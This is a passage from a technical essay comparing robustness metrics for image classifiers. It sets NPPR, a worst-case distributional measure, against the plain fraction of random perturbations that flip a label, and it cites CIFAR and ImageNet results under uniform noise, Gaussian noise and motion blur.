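Every mixture's rate falls between the rates for uniform noise and the attack, as the theory requires. But NPPR is about as sensitive to the radius as the plain fraction. A fourfold increase in radius multiplies the uniform rate by about nine and the mixture rates by seven to twelve.

Wang and colleagues prove that letting the distribution depend on the image cannot lower the highest violation rate, because the distribution can still ignore the image. In the table, however, the image-dependent mixtures have lower rates at 16/255 than the mixture that is the same for every image. The search must therefore have missed worse distributions, so the true NPPR is lower than these estimates.

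Comparisons between networks are less certain because the score depends on which network supplies the features for the mixture. At 16/255, ResNet50 scores 86.8% and ResNet18 scores 76.3% when each uses its own features. When ResNet50 uses ResNet18's features instead, its score falls to 80.1%. Much of the gap therefore came from a weaker search on ResNet50. Rankings can also change with the radius. On CIFAR-100, WideResNet50 has the lowest NPPR of four networks at 4/255 (94.1%) and the highest at 32/255 (28.3%).

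NPPR still depends on the radius and norm of the ball, and also on the chosen family of distributions. When Wang and colleagues dropped the smooth enlargement and fitted the mixture directly to the pixels, the violation rate for the label-dependent mixture at 16/255 rose from 35% to 63%. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside the ball. For example, ResNet50 kept only 76% of its clean accuracy under the mildest level of motion blur, compared with its estimated NPPR of 87%.

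### The case for the plain fraction

If the noise source is known, the fraction's dependence on the radius is an advantage. Suppose a camera stores 16 levels per colour value. Rounding then changes each value by at most 8.5/255. If the errors are roughly uniform and independent, the running example's fraction at that radius is 0.47%, so about one in 200 images like it would change label. Because the camera's rounding determines the radius, norm and sampling rule, the fraction estimates a real risk, and two networks can be compared on it directly.

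Wang, Webb and Rainforth make this case for random disturbances such as sensor noise. They imagine a medical classifier that withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the rest. A network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall would be safer for patients, even if it is fully robust on far fewer scans. Averaging the violation fraction over representative images gives the expected error rate in use, and one noisy copy of each image is often enough to estimate it.

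Their CIFAR-10 results show why the radius should match the application. Under uniform noise of about 8/255, a network with standard training classified 89.4% of test images correctly, and an adversarially trained one classified 88.1% correctly. At about 25/255, the standard network's accuracy fell to 57.6%, while the adversarially trained network's was 86.1%. A buyer who knows the noise level can choose between the networks, but a summary without the radius would omit the reason for the choice.

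Noise tests can also expose defences that only appear to work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had stopped attacks by making gradients useless rather than by removing nearby failures. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

Few image papers connect their noise to a real source. Robey and colleagues use boxes of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which are standard radii for adversarial attacks, not measurements of a camera or sensor. Wang, Webb and Rainforth acknowledge that real disturbances usually can't be modeled exactly, and recommend a distribution that covers the disturbances of concern. Uniform box noise may not cover them. In their experiments, a ResNet18 kept 97% of its clean CIFAR-10 accuracy under uniform noise of radius 16/255, but only 74% under mild motion blur.
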